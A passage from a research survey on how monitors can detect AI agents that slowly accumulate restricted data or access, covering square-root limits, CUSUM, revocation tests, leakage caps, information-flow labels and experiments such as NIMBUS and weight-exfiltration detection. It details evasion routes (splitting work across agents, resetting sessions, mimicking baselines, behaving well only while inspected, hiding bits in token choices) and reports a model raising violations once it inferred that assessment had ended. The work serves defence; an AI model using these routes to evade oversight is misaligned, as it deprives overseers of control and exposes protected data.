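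An agent's log consists of countable events, so a queue of jobs is a closer model for it than radio noise. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) studies a queue in which Bob slips extra jobs in among those of Willie's own customers. Willie examines either how many jobs the server completes in each busy period or how long each period lasts. With either measurement, the number of extra jobs Bob can hide grows as the square root of the number of observations. If Bob's extra jobs grow faster than that, Willie can reliably detect them. The number of jobs per busy period is at least as informative as the period's length.

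### When the monitor never stops watching

In Bash and colleagues' model, Willie knows when a transmission would have started and collects all *n* observations before deciding whether one occurred. A monitor for agents has neither advantage. *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces Willie's single test with three sequential detectors: a Shewhart test, CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts. Alice succeeds if she finishes transmitting before the alarm, so she exploits the detection delay.

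In all three cases, she can send more when the average run length is longer, because detection then takes longer. In the numerical results, though, the amount she can send undetected peaks at an intermediate transmission time and then declines. Against CUSUM, there is also a limit to how safe she can be, however faint her signal, because the detector may raise an alarm by chance while she is transmitting.

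In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) calculate how much damage an adversary can do before CUSUM raises an alarm. They model the monitor's data as a continuous random process whose average drift changes when the attack begins, and they define damage as the drift multiplied by the detection delay. If γ is the average run length, the damage is at most of order √γ. When damage reaches that order, the delay is proportional to γ, so the true alarm arrives on the same timescale as false ones. The usual theory, which assumes a fixed change, gives a delay proportional to log γ.

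In the running example, with an average run length of exactly a million steps, their formulas give a worst case of about 76 excess records, collected over some 230,000 steps. This is much lower than 520 because the calculation assumes a detector built for the agent's actual rate, with a threshold as low as the run length allows instead of the cautious 13.8.

Damage may not be proportional to the excess rate, however. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) models the damage per step as the KL divergence raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, and the worst total then grows as γ<sup>1−ρ</sup>. Counting records corresponds to ρ = ½, which gives the square root again. If ρ is ¼, the worst total grows as γ<sup>3/4</sup>. Harm then falls more slowly than the number of records taken, which might describe an agent that picks the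 most valuable records when it can take only a few.

### Revoking permission

These limits apply to what an agent can gather before a single alarm. If the organisation dismisses each alarm as false and resets the monitor, the agent can start again, and the total grows in proportion to the number of resets. The overall total is limited only if an alarm has lasting consequences.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analyses a monitor that permanently revokes an agent's permission to operate. The agent has up to H tasks, each of which either produces a violation or doesn't. The monitor runs a mixture test over H possible violation rates above the reference rate p<sub>0</sub>, and it revokes permission when the evidence reaches 1/α. If the true rate never exceeds p<sub>0</sub>, the chance of a wrongful revocation is at most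 α. For H of at least 8, the number of violations in excess of the reference rate is at most

√[½H(ln(H/α) + c)] + 1, where c = (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/(4p<sub>0</sub>).

This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, however the attacker behaves and even if the attacker can see the monitor's running total. Until the alarm, no rate in the mixture can have more than H/α in evidence, and a count too far above the reference would push the evidence for the nearest rate past that limit.

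With a million steps and a 1% chance of wrongful revocation, Singh's general formula allows about 4,600 excess records in the running example. The formula is loose because it has to cover every possible baseline. Using the variance of a 1% baseline in the same argument gives about 600, close to the 520 derived above.

A test tuned to a single alternative offers no such protection. Singh proves that the excess it allows can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, even if the attacker acts at a constant rate and never looks at the monitor. If such a test is tuned to 2% and the agent's rate is 1.2%, the test has less than a 10% chance of ever raising an alarm, and the agent collects about 2,000 excess records per million steps.

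Singh also calculated the best possible attack on each monitor for two simulated robot tasks. Over 100 episodes, the expected excess was 13.7 and 14.5 violations under the mixture, compared with 35.2 and 24.4 under the single-alternative test. Doubling the number of episodes multiplied the mixture's figures by a little over 1.4, or about √2.

In a live test, the attacker knew the monitor's exact rule and could see its current evidence. Violations averaged 12.00 per 24 assigned tasks without monitoring, 4.71 with the single-alternative monitor, and 3.81 with the mixture monitor. The mixture monitor revoked permission in 45 of 48 deployments. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 control deployments without attacks.

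Much of the reduction in violations came from stopping agents early, which cut the average number of tasks run from 24.00 to 12.21. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so the missing tasks alone can explain roughly 70% of the reduction. The rest reflects a lower rate of violations while the agents were running. A wrongful revocation would harm an organisation that depends on the work, and 48 clean deployments are too few to show that such errors are rare over months of use.

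### Measuring a monitor by the damage it allows

Detection rates are of little use for comparing monitors when the attacker adapts to them. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays below the threshold, so every detector has a detection rate of zero by definition. They therefore compare detectors by the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, at a given average time between false alarms.

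They applied this measure to a room-sized water treatment plant. In one experiment, false sensor readings hid the true water level in a tank, which overflowed if the hidden deviation reached 0.3 metres. Tests that judged each reading separately could prevent an overflow only with very tight thresholds, which caused many false alarms. A version of CUSUM prevented an overflow with one false alarm every 170 minutes. The comparison covered 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average.

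In another experiment, an attacker tried to lower the water's pH below 5, which would damage filters and pipes. The monitor predicted each pH reading and tested the difference between the prediction and the measurement. With the most detailed of three prediction models, the attacker needed more than 5 minutes to get below 5 undetected, compared with less than 3 minutes with the other two. The attacker could eventually succeed against all three. This version of CUSUM subtracts a fixed allowance for ordinary error at every step, so an attack that stays within the allowance can continue indefinitely without an alarm. Singh's single-alternative test has the same weakness.

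For agents, the equivalent measure would be the number of excess restricted records an agent could gather per week without being detected, with the detector set to allow, say, one false alarm per month. An organisation could use it to compare a simple counter with an elaborate model and decide whether the remaining damage is acceptable. The hard part is finding the worst undetected behaviour. Urbina and colleagues could calculate it because known equations describe how water behaves, but no one has an equally reliable model of what an agent's next task will require.

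### What weakens the limit

The simplest way to exceed the limit is to split the work among several identities. Suppose 100 agents share the million steps, and each has its own monitor with the same threshold. Each agent takes 10,000 steps and can hide about 52 excess records, so together they can hide about 5,200. Dividing the same work among *m* separately monitored agents multiplies the total they can hide by √m.

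A monitor that resets at the end of each session creates the same problem with only one agent. With sessions of 500 steps, the evidence reaches 13.8 on average only if the agent takes about 16 excess records in a single session. Over the 2,000 sessions in a million steps, that comes to about 31,000 records. The approximation for small ε doesn't work at such high rates, so this figure uses the exact KL divergence. The monitor could be very accurate on individual sessions and still miss excess records totaling three times the number the agent's work requires.

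*Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) notes that the square root law may not hold when the warden is unsure of the baseline, meaning the distribution of the noise. Huang and colleagues list further exceptions from earlier work, including cases where the warden doesn't know when transmission might begin and cases where a third party adds interference. In these cases, Alice may be able to send at a constant rate indefinitely.

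In the running example, suppose the true baseline is 1%, but the monitor has to treat any rate up to 1.05% as innocent. The agent can then take 500 excess records in every million steps without creating any evidence against itself. Over the first million steps, this is about the same as the square-root limit. Over 100 million steps, it comes to 50,000 records, while the square-root limit is 5,200. Few organisations could know an agent's normal rate to within a twentieth of its value, especially when its assignments change, so for long-running agents, uncertainty about the baseline is probably a bigger problem than the choice of test.

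If the agent's behaviour matches the baseline on every feature that the monitor observes, KL is zero, so more observations add no evidence and there is no limit to derive. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) explicitly excludes this case. It proves the square-root law for channels with a finite set of symbols, on the condition that no mixture of the sender's other symbols reproduces the output of a silent channel. If a mixture did, the sender could transmit while the channel looked exactly as it does during silence. Similarly, if a monitor only counts restricted reads, an agent that keeps to the 1% rate could misuse up to 10,000 records per million steps without giving the monitor any evidence.

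An agent may also match the baseline only while someone is checking, so passing a test is a poor reason to stop monitoring it. Singh proves that no pre-deployment test that usually passes honest systems can prevent this behavior if the attacker can tell when the inspection has ended and nobody monitors the agent afterwards. The expected excess then grows in proportion to the number of uninspected tasks. In an experiment with simulated banking tasks, all 48 assessed histories passed. Singh then continued each one with and without an attack. Violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it.

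### Pooling, richer features and hidden rules

The most direct way to counter splitting is to pool the evidence. If a monitor adds up the evidence from all 100 agents before comparing it with the threshold, the total again covers a million steps, and the limit returns to about 520. Carrying evidence across sessions has the same effect for a single agent.

It is hard to know which agents belong together. Suppose the 100 are scattered among 10,000 and nothing links them. A mixture test could cover every possible group of 100, but there are about e<sup>557</sup> such groups, so the threshold for the right one would have to rise from 13.8 to about 571. The group could then take about 3,400 records without an alarm, which is better than 5,200 but more than six times the limit for a known group. Reliable information about who operates each agent therefore helps far more than a better search through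 the logs.

Pooling can also hide a single offender, because its excess is small compared with the chance variation in the total for 100 agents. The organisation should therefore keep the individual totals too. Averaging an individual test with a pooled one adds only ln 2, or about 0.7, to the log of the threshold that either test must reach to raise an alarm by itself.

Richer features help by giving the monitor more evidence per step. If additional features quadruple the KL divergence, the total an agent can gather without an alarm falls by half. Richer features can also expose behaviour that matches the baseline on a single count. For example, an agent that reads the usual number of records for the wrong purpose may open unusual combinations of files or leave its assigned work unfinished. *An Efficient Analytical Solution to Thwart DDoS Attacks in Public Domain* (2012) reports simulations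 in which low-rate floods of network traffic were almost undetectable by volume alone. They were easy to detect when the monitor also tracked a measure of traffic flows, even though the attack came from many machines. This is weak evidence about agents, because the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the extra measure.

The most valuable feature may be a prediction of which restricted records each task needs. If it accounted for 99% of legitimate reads, the monitor could ignore those and watch only for unpredicted reads, which would occur in 0.01% of legitimate steps. An agent could then gather fewer than 60 records per million steps without an alarm. In the plant experiments of Urbina and colleagues, better predictions also left less room for an undetected attack. But each added feature needs its own baseline, and a poor baseline can weaken detection more than the feature improves it. An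 agent could also easily manipulate a prediction based on its own account of its task.

Hiding the monitor's rules from the agent has some theoretical support. Bash and colleagues show that if Alice has no lower bound on the noise at Willie's receiver, she can safely send only an amount that grows more slowly than √n. Singh considers an evaluator who secretly picks the test's setting at random. If the attacker acts at a constant rate, the expected damage is never higher than it would be if the attacker knew the setting, and it is lower unless one rate is best against every setting. Random settings don't help against an attacker who waits until the inspection is over.

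Secrecy may also be hard to maintain, because an agent can learn about a monitor's settings from its responses. Huang and colleagues note that Alice could estimate the average run length by recording when Willie reacts to alarms. Singh tested a related possibility by hiding the end of an assessment from a language model that controlled the attacks, giving it only a signal that was correct 80% of the time. The model's average estimate of the probability that the assessment had ended was 0.07 before the end and 0.74 after it. After the assessment, there were 2.07 violations per eight tasks, compared with 1.41 when the model received random signals. This increase is less certain than it looks, because its interval includes zero when undefined outcomes are counted against the finding. Still, the model's estimates show that it could infer much of what the evaluator had tried to hide. It is safer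 to use a monitor whose guarantee holds even when the agent knows the rule, such as Singh's mixture monitor, and to treat secrecy as an extra precaution.

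## Limits on total disclosure

A statistical test can't detect misuse that looks exactly like ordinary work. A leakage budget avoids this problem by setting a fixed cap on the total information that one party may receive. The monitor counts what an agent has received and stops it at the cap, however normal its reads look.

Modern logs make this count easy to keep, but deciding what to count is harder because an agent can infer a fact that no answer contained.

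### Inference from permitted queries

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) demonstrates this with a table of 12 university employees. The database gives only counts and totals, and refuses any query that matches fewer than 2 or more than 10 people. A questioner wants to find out Dodd's salary and knows that she is a woman and a computer science professor. A direct query would match only Dodd, so the database would refuse it.

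The questioner instead makes four queries that the rule allows. The first two ask how many employees are women (five) and how many are women who are not computer science professors (four). The difference confirms that Dodd is the only match. The other two ask for the total salary of each group. The five women earn $90,000 and the four earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000.

This method requires some prior knowledge of Dodd. Denning and colleagues also describe a "general tracker", a single group that a questioner can use to get any forbidden total without prior knowledge of anyone. In this table, the seven men can serve as the tracker. The questioner asks for the total salary of the forbidden group plus all the men, then for the group plus all the women, and adds the two answers. This counts the group twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for the whole table leaves only the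 group's total. For Dodd, the calculation is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000, which is again $15,000.

Almost all databases have a general tracker, and it is usually easy to find. Denning and colleagues conclude that restrictions on group size would not protect individual records, even if they were severe enough to make the database useless for statistics. A cap on the number of queries wouldn't help much either, since two totals were enough to reveal Dodd's salary. The monitor has to check what the answers reveal together.

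### Auditing queries and refusals

Query auditing performs this check. Before the database answers, an auditor determines whether the new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal a protected value. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish this online form from offline auditing, which searches a finished list of queries and answers for breaches. An online auditor could give the total for all five women but would then have to refuse the total for the other four.

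Refusals can reveal information too. Suppose a questioner asks for the highest salary among Cook, Dodd and Flynn, and the answer is $25,000. The questioner then asks for the highest salary among Dodd and Flynn. If that is also $25,000, the auditor can answer, because the questioner still won't know exactly what any one of the three earns. If it is lower, the answer would show that Cook earns $25,000, so the auditor refuses. But a questioner who knows how the auditor works can infer Cook's salary from the refusal.

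Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing in 2005. The auditor decides whether to refuse by looking only at the new query and the earlier queries and answers, never at the new answer. The questioner could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing. But the auditor must refuse the query about Dodd and Flynn even when the true answer would be harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another method that avoids leaks through refusals, for mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and other statistics.

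A leakage budget for agents can have the same flaw. Suppose a monitor deducts ten units for a medical file that contains a cancer diagnosis and one unit for any other, and shows the agent how much of its budget remains. If the agent has five units left and the monitor blocks a file for exceeding the budget, the agent learns that the file contains a cancer diagnosis without opening it. The deduction should therefore depend only on information the agent already has, such as the type of file it has requested.

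### Adding up privacy loss

Differential privacy measures disclosure without requiring anyone to work out every possible inference. The database adds random noise to each answer, and a number ε (unrelated to the excess rate in the square-root limit) caps how much the answer can reveal about any one person. In the simplest version, adding, removing or changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any answer by at most e<sup>ε</sup>. With ε = 1, someone who thought it 50% likely that a person had a certain illness could become at most 73% confident because of that person's record.

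The basic composition rule is that losses add up:

ε<sub>total</sub> = ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub> + … + ε<sub>k</sub>.

A total budget of 1 therefore allows 100 queries at 0.01 each, or 60 queries at 0.01 and four at 0.1. Queries that use less of the budget get noisier answers. At ε = 0.01, a count is off by 100 on average, which hardly matters for a city but makes the answer useless for a small department. If Dodd's questioner used the whole budget on the two counts, at 0.5 each, the noise in their difference would have a standard deviation of 4, enough to hide the true difference of 1.

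The basic rule assumes the worst case for every query. In practice, some answers reveal less than the maximum and others point in the wrong direction, so the total usually grows more slowly. If the organisation accepts a small probability δ that the loss will exceed the bound, *k* queries at the same ε cost at most

ε(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)k + ε√[2k ln(1/δ)].

With δ at one in a million, a budget of 1 covers 337 queries at 0.01, instead of 100.

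This formula requires the number of queries and the ε of each to be fixed in advance, but an agent usually chooses its next query after seeing the last answer. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines two tools for this case. A privacy filter cuts off access before the loss exceeds a preset budget, except with probability δ. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and gives a running upper bound on the loss.

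Rogers and colleagues prove that the basic rule works for both tools, even if the questioner chooses each ε along the way. The square-root formula doesn't, because a questioner could keep going until the loss happened to be unusually high and then stop. Repeated significance tests fail for the same reason. A filter can still achieve nearly the same bound as the square-root formula, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later matched the formula, including its constants. An odometer has to be correct at every moment, not just at one preset limit, so its bound is sometimes unavoidably looser, by at most a factor of about √(log log *n*) for a database of *n* records, which is a small difference.

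An organisation that can settle on a budget should therefore use a filter. However, *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that the natural filter for one newer version of differential privacy can fail.

The greater limitation is that differential privacy suits only statistics. An agent answering a customer's complaint needs that customer's real record, and adding noise would make the record useless. For such work, the organisation has to limit what leaves its systems.

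### A cap on hidden messages in DNS

Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues tested such a limit on real traffic in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (2013). The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Most organisations have to allow these lookups, and an intruder can hide data in them. No single lookup would reveal someone who sends one bit a day by looking up one of two ordinary names.

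Paxson and colleagues estimated how much information DNS lookups could carry, rather than looking for suspicious names. They grouped each day's lookups by computer and by registered domain, then compressed the names, times and types of lookup with standard tools such as gzip. Anyone could reconstruct the original sequence from the compressed version, so the compressed size is an upper bound on the information in the sequence, whatever code the intruder uses. In tests with hidden files of known size, the estimates were 5–11% too high.

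The system flagged a domain when one computer might have sent it more than 4 kB in a day. Once an analyst had inspected a domain, the system stopped flagging it. The table gives the results for the three networks where Paxson and colleagues could see individual computers.

| Network | Lookups | Days | Domains flagged | Confirmed tunnels | Flagged in a typical week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research laboratory | 57 billion | 1,212 | 362 | 0 | 2.0 |
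| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 73 billion | 2,565 | 433 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Supercomputer centre | 12 billion | 1,642 | 38 | 0 | 0.15 |

Of the 833 flagged domains, 621 belonged to benign services such as antivirus and software licensing, 116 were flagged because of misconfigured computers, and four involved malware. Staff at Berkeley had set up the two tunnels to get free internet access at WiFi hotspots.

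The study covered 230 billion lookups and found 59 confirmed tunnels. Of these, 57 came from a data set dominated by a large American internet provider, where the threshold was 10 kB and the system flagged 5,256 domains. At least 52 of the 57 belonged to products for evading censorship or getting free WiFi. The method therefore finds hidden channels, but the study confirmed no case of data theft.

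Compression kept the number of false alarms manageable by removing a lot of repetition. Simply counting the bytes in each computer's lookups would have produced 200 times as many alerts. At the industrial laboratory, lowering the cap from 4 kB to 256 bytes would have increased the analysts' work about fiftyfold.

A cap of 4 kB a day protects a large archive much better than it protects a password. It limits each domain to about 1.5 MB a year, but one day's allowance is enough for 256 passwords of 16 characters. Paxson and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder could multiply the total by using several domains or several infected computers. The list of inspected domains creates another gap, because an intruder could take over a domain that an analyst has already cleared.

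### Labels that travel with the data

Compression measures everything in a message, secret or not. Information-flow control instead tracks where data came from and who may receive it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that does this for agents.

In FIDES, each piece of data has a label that lists its permitted readers and shows whether its source is trusted. When an agent combines data, only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before the agent sends an email, ordinary program code checks that every recipient is a permitted reader. The code can also block important actions that untrusted data may have influenced.

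With simple labels, reading one confidential file would restrict everything the agent did afterwards. FIDES avoids this by keeping the file in a variable that the agent can pass to a tool without reading. If the agent needs information from the file, a separate model with no tools can read it and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. It also completed 8% more tasks under those policies than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o.

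Labels are less effective against slow accumulation. They control where data may go, but not how much an agent with permission reads. They also don't solve the aggregation problem. If everyone may read each of two items, the rule for combining labels lets everyone read them together, even if the combination is sensitive.

FIDES doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions, either. If an agent books a specialist only when a medical file mentions a certain disease, the booking reveals the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues decided against preventing such leaks because that would block nearly every publicly visible action after an agent had used confidential data.

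Yes-or-no answers can also add up. A policy might allow each answer because it reveals at most one bit, but 128 of them could reveal an entire 128-bit encryption key. Labels therefore need a running total of the bits released. Costa and colleagues note that their system could check an agent's whole history of actions, and a designer could add the total to that check. *L3M* (2026), a design for controlling agents, would count each message as the most information it could carry. A choice among 256 options would count as 8 bits, however much private data the agent had read to make it.

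### Estimating bits per query

Counting every possible bit toward a disclosure limit is safe, but an agent that writes long reports would quickly reach the limit. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, instead estimate how much each reply from a language model helps an attacker reach a particular goal. They tested seven models with attacks meant to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers or recover text that the model was supposed to have forgotten.

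Attackers needed about a thousand queries to succeed when they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities of its words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. When attackers adapted to earlier replies, doubling the estimated leakage roughly halved the number of queries they needed. Showing an agent's reasoning to outside users can therefore let attackers succeed with far fewer queries.

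Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a minimum number of queries, log<sub>2</sub>(1/p)/I, where *I* is the leakage per query in bits and *p* is the attacker's probability of failure. This can't serve as a general guarantee. If a single reply reveals a yes-or-no secret, it leaks one bit and the attacker needs one query, but the formula gives a minimum of seven when *p* is 1%. Their bound for a secret with *K* equally likely values is sounder:

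N ≥ [(1 − p) log<sub>2</sub> K − 1]/I.

An attacker who wants a 99% chance of finding a 128-bit key therefore needs about 126 bits in total.

Another problem is that Kaneko and Baldwin's methods produce lower bounds on *I*. The true leakage could be higher, so a budget based on their figures could allow too much leakage. A cap needs an upper bound, such as the one from compression, but that bound may be too loose to be useful for ordinary prose.

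### What a cap needs

A cap needs a unit that reflects sensitivity, and no single unit does this for everything an agent can accumulate. A count of records misses Dodd's salary. Counting bits gives a press release the same weight as a password, and neither unit measures the access a credential gives. Short secrets are especially hard to protect. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tested a ledger for an assistant that answers questions with the help of private documents. A cap of 16 nats (about 23 bits) per answer preserved much of the benefit, but that is more than enough to disclose a random six-digit code.

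A cap on total disclosure also needs an identity that the agent or its operator can't reset. Two users could each request one of the totals that together reveal Dodd's salary, then compare answers. If 100 agents have separate caps, together they can gather 100 times as much as one. Caps are more vulnerable to being split across agents than statistical tests are, because dividing a fixed amount of work among 100 agents multiplies the excess they can hide from a test by only ten.

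One solution is to attach the budget to the data, so that everyone who uses a file draws on the same allowance, but one careless agent can then use it up for everyone. *PlanTwin* (2026) tested such budgets over a session of 58 tasks. By the end, the agent had exhausted them in all ten areas of work. The average quality score for its plans barely fell, from 0.773 to 0.767, but the score for coding dropped from 0.753 to 0.520 because coding tasks repeatedly involved the same objects.

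Legitimate work must also fit under the cap. *MNC* (2026) varied a cumulative budget for messages between agents. Loosening the budget raised task success from 42% to 57%, but measured leakage also rose, from 0.012 to 0.048. Doubling the loosest of these budgets increased leakage to 0.062 without raising success further, so an organisation can at least find the budget above which task success stops improving.

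In the running example, normal work requires about 10,000 restricted records per million steps. A cap of 10,500 would almost never interrupt that work and would limit the excess to about 500 records, close to the 520 that a statistical test allows. But the organisation would have to renew the cap every million steps for the work to continue. Over 100 million steps, renewed caps would allow about 50,000 excess records, compared with 5,200 for a test that carries its evidence forward. An agent could also misuse its entire normal allowance without reaching the cap.

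Caps are therefore most useful for things that legitimate work rarely needs. The DNS limit was practical because most computers have little new information to send to any one domain. For an agent that handles insurance claims all day, normal and harmful volumes of medical records overlap, but the agent may have no reason to send more than a few bytes of them to an outside address.

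## Experiments on language models and agents

Hardly any experiments test whether a monitor can catch an agent that slowly accumulates data or access. The two closest involve a model that leaks passwords a little at a time and a compromised server that hides data in a model's choice of words. Other studies test harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests, or attacks that take two to eight turns. Researchers have tried several other promising monitors only on ordinary failures, such as wrong answers and endless loops. Adding up evidence across steps usually worked better than judging each step separately, but the slowest attacks often escaped detection.

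### A cumulative leakage score

The text an agent works from often includes passwords and access keys alongside web pages or emails from strangers. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, studied attacks that get a model to reveal such a secret gradually, perhaps one character per turn, so that no single reply looks like a password.

Their monitor, NIMBUS, gives each reply a score in bits. A small neural network called the critic sees the reply, the conversation so far and 17 sets of secrets, of which one is real and 16 are decoys. It then estimates which set the reply came from. If it gives the real set a probability of *p*, the score is

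score = log<sub>2</sub>(17*p*).

If a reply reveals nothing, the critic can only guess, so *p* is about 1/17 and the score is about zero. The highest possible score, when *p* is 1, is log<sub>2</sub> 17, or 4.09 bits. NIMBUS adds up the scores over the conversation. It edits the reply when the total reaches 90% of a budget and blocks it at 100%. The budget in the main test was 10 bits, so NIMBUS could not block anything before the third reply.

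Chauhan and Revankar tested this on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight turns that leaked a little.

| Method | Conversations caught | False blocks | Average turn of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative score | 90% | 0% | 9 |
| Safety classifier (Llama Guard), each turn separately | 12% | 4% | 18 |
| Fake credentials planted as traps | 6% | 0% | not given |
| Search for the exact secret | 0% | 0% | none |

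With only 50 conversations, the true detection rate of the cumulative score could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

The absence of false blocks is weaker evidence than it looks, because every test conversation contained an attack and the harmless data consisted of 1,000 prompts rather than long conversations. If NIMBUS scored those prompts one at a time, no score could exceed 4.09 bits, so a 10-bit budget could not have caused a false block. Long harmless conversations would be a harder test because the total never resets, unlike in CUSUM. If ordinary replies scored 0.01 bits on average, the budget would run out after 1,000 turns.

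The method behind the critic gives a lower bound on the information revealed, so keeping the total below 10 bits doesn't guarantee that less than 10 bits leaked. A reply that contains an entire 128-bit key scores at most 4.09 bits, because telling the real set from 16 decoys takes no more than that. A reply in a code that the critic hasn't learned might score nothing. Compression, as used in the DNS study, gives an upper bound instead.

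The conversations that NIMBUS missed had most of their attack turns early and ended before the total reached the threshold. An attacker could also start a new conversation, which resets the total unless the operator stores it across sessions. The most serious gap for agents is that NIMBUS reads only replies in ordinary language, while agents mostly use credentials in the arguments of tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call the failure to read these arguments a severe blind spot. An agent could move data through its tools for weeks without writing any of it in a reply.

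The fake credentials did badly because they trigger an alarm only if one appears in the output. They may be more useful against an agent that collects whole credentials. If an agent can't tell *m* real credentials from *k* fake ones and takes one at random, the chance of taking a fake is *k*/(*m* + *k*). The chance of taking at least one fake grows as the agent takes more. If 5% of the credentials in a large store are fake, an agent that takes 50 at random has a 92% chance. But an agent that can see which credential belongs to which working tool can avoid the fakes.

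Chauhan and Revankar also trained a detector on a model's internal activity to catch attempts to reach a credential before the model writes anything. On single prompts, it had a false-positive rate of 1.5% and an AUC of 0.998. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector needs access to the model's internals, and the experiment didn't include slow leaks.

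### Leaks from a model server

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, studied a compromised server rather than an agent. The attacker controls the server that runs a language model and wants to send out the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or some other secret. At many points in a reply, several next tokens are plausible, so the attacker can encode bits in the choice between them while the reply still reads normally.

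The model's owner can check a reply by rerunning its prompt on a trusted server. The original server was supposed to use a known random seed, so the owner can work out which token it should have picked at each position. Small rounding differences between machines make this check noisy, because they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked. Across four models, 41–87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch. Mismatches occurred in roughly 10–40% of the closest ties, but in less than 0.1% of the cases where the correct token should have won by the widest margins.

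The monitor therefore checks seven conditions for each reply: whether it contains any mismatch at all, and whether it contains one above each of six margins. A sample of 125 honest replies gives a cautious upper bound, *q*, on how often each condition normally occurs. The monitor runs an e-process for each condition and, after every reply, multiplies its evidence by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the reply meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier replies. If the condition occurs no more often than *q*, the multiplier is at most 1 on average. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven e-processes reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, of which half covers the possibility that the calibration sample was misleading.

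When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 attack streams for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. It raised none in the honest streams, which were 250 replies long. A rule that judged each token separately raised an alarm in 98.4–100% of honest streams and missed all of these attacks.

That rule classed a token as dangerous if it was both unlikely under the seed and low in the model's own ranking. The attacker always chose highly ranked tokens, while rounding errors occasionally produced mismatches among low-ranked ones. The comparison is somewhat harsh, though, because earlier researchers had designed the rule to classify tokens and left open when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to raise one at the first dangerous token.

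Even quick detection may be too late to protect a small secret. At the estimated leak rates and with replies of normal length, the attacker could send about 130 bits from the smallest model before the median alarm, enough for a 128-bit key, and about 740 bits from the model with the highest leak rate.

An attacker who knows the seed can limit its leaks to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The table shows how often the monitor caught this attacker within 250 replies. The slowest leaks carried 0.007–0.010 bits per token and the fastest 0.030–0.047.

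| Model | Slowest leak | Middle rate | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two models had more honest mismatches at wide margins, which raised their upper bounds. The baseline was again imprecise, so the attacker's mismatches added little beyond what the monitor had to treat as normal. At its fastest rate, the attacker could send about 2,100 bits from Qwen3-30B-A3B in 250 replies without detection. That is enough for sixteen 128-bit keys, but sending the model's weights at that rate would take around 16 trillion tokens.

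Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues created the 1,000 streams in each setting by resampling a single set of 250 replies. They therefore show how much the order and mix of replies matter, but not how the monitor would handle new kinds of prompts. The guarantee on false alarms also assumes that the prompts, model and hardware are the same as during calibration.

Another limitation is that every attack stream began with the attack already under way. The monitor doesn't bet on a condition until its frequency over all earlier replies exceeds *q*, so a long honest history would delay detection. For example, a condition that never occurs in the calibration sample still gets an upper bound *q* of 5.6%. If it also never occurs in 10,000 honest replies and then occurs in half of all attack replies, the monitor first bets on it after about 1,270 attack replies. Starting new e-processes regularly, as e-detectors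 do, should largely prevent this delay.

A monitor for agents would also lack this design's main advantage, which is that the model's owner can calculate the correct token at every position. No one can rerun an analyst's assignment to find out exactly which files the agent should have opened.

### Harmful tasks split across requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies how people can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Its main test used 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and gave the correct answer to 1.3%. With the most effective splitting method, attackers got the correct answer to 50.6%.

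Splitting also made the attacks harder to detect. When Llama Guard classified requests one at a time, its AUC was 0.60 for split tasks, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

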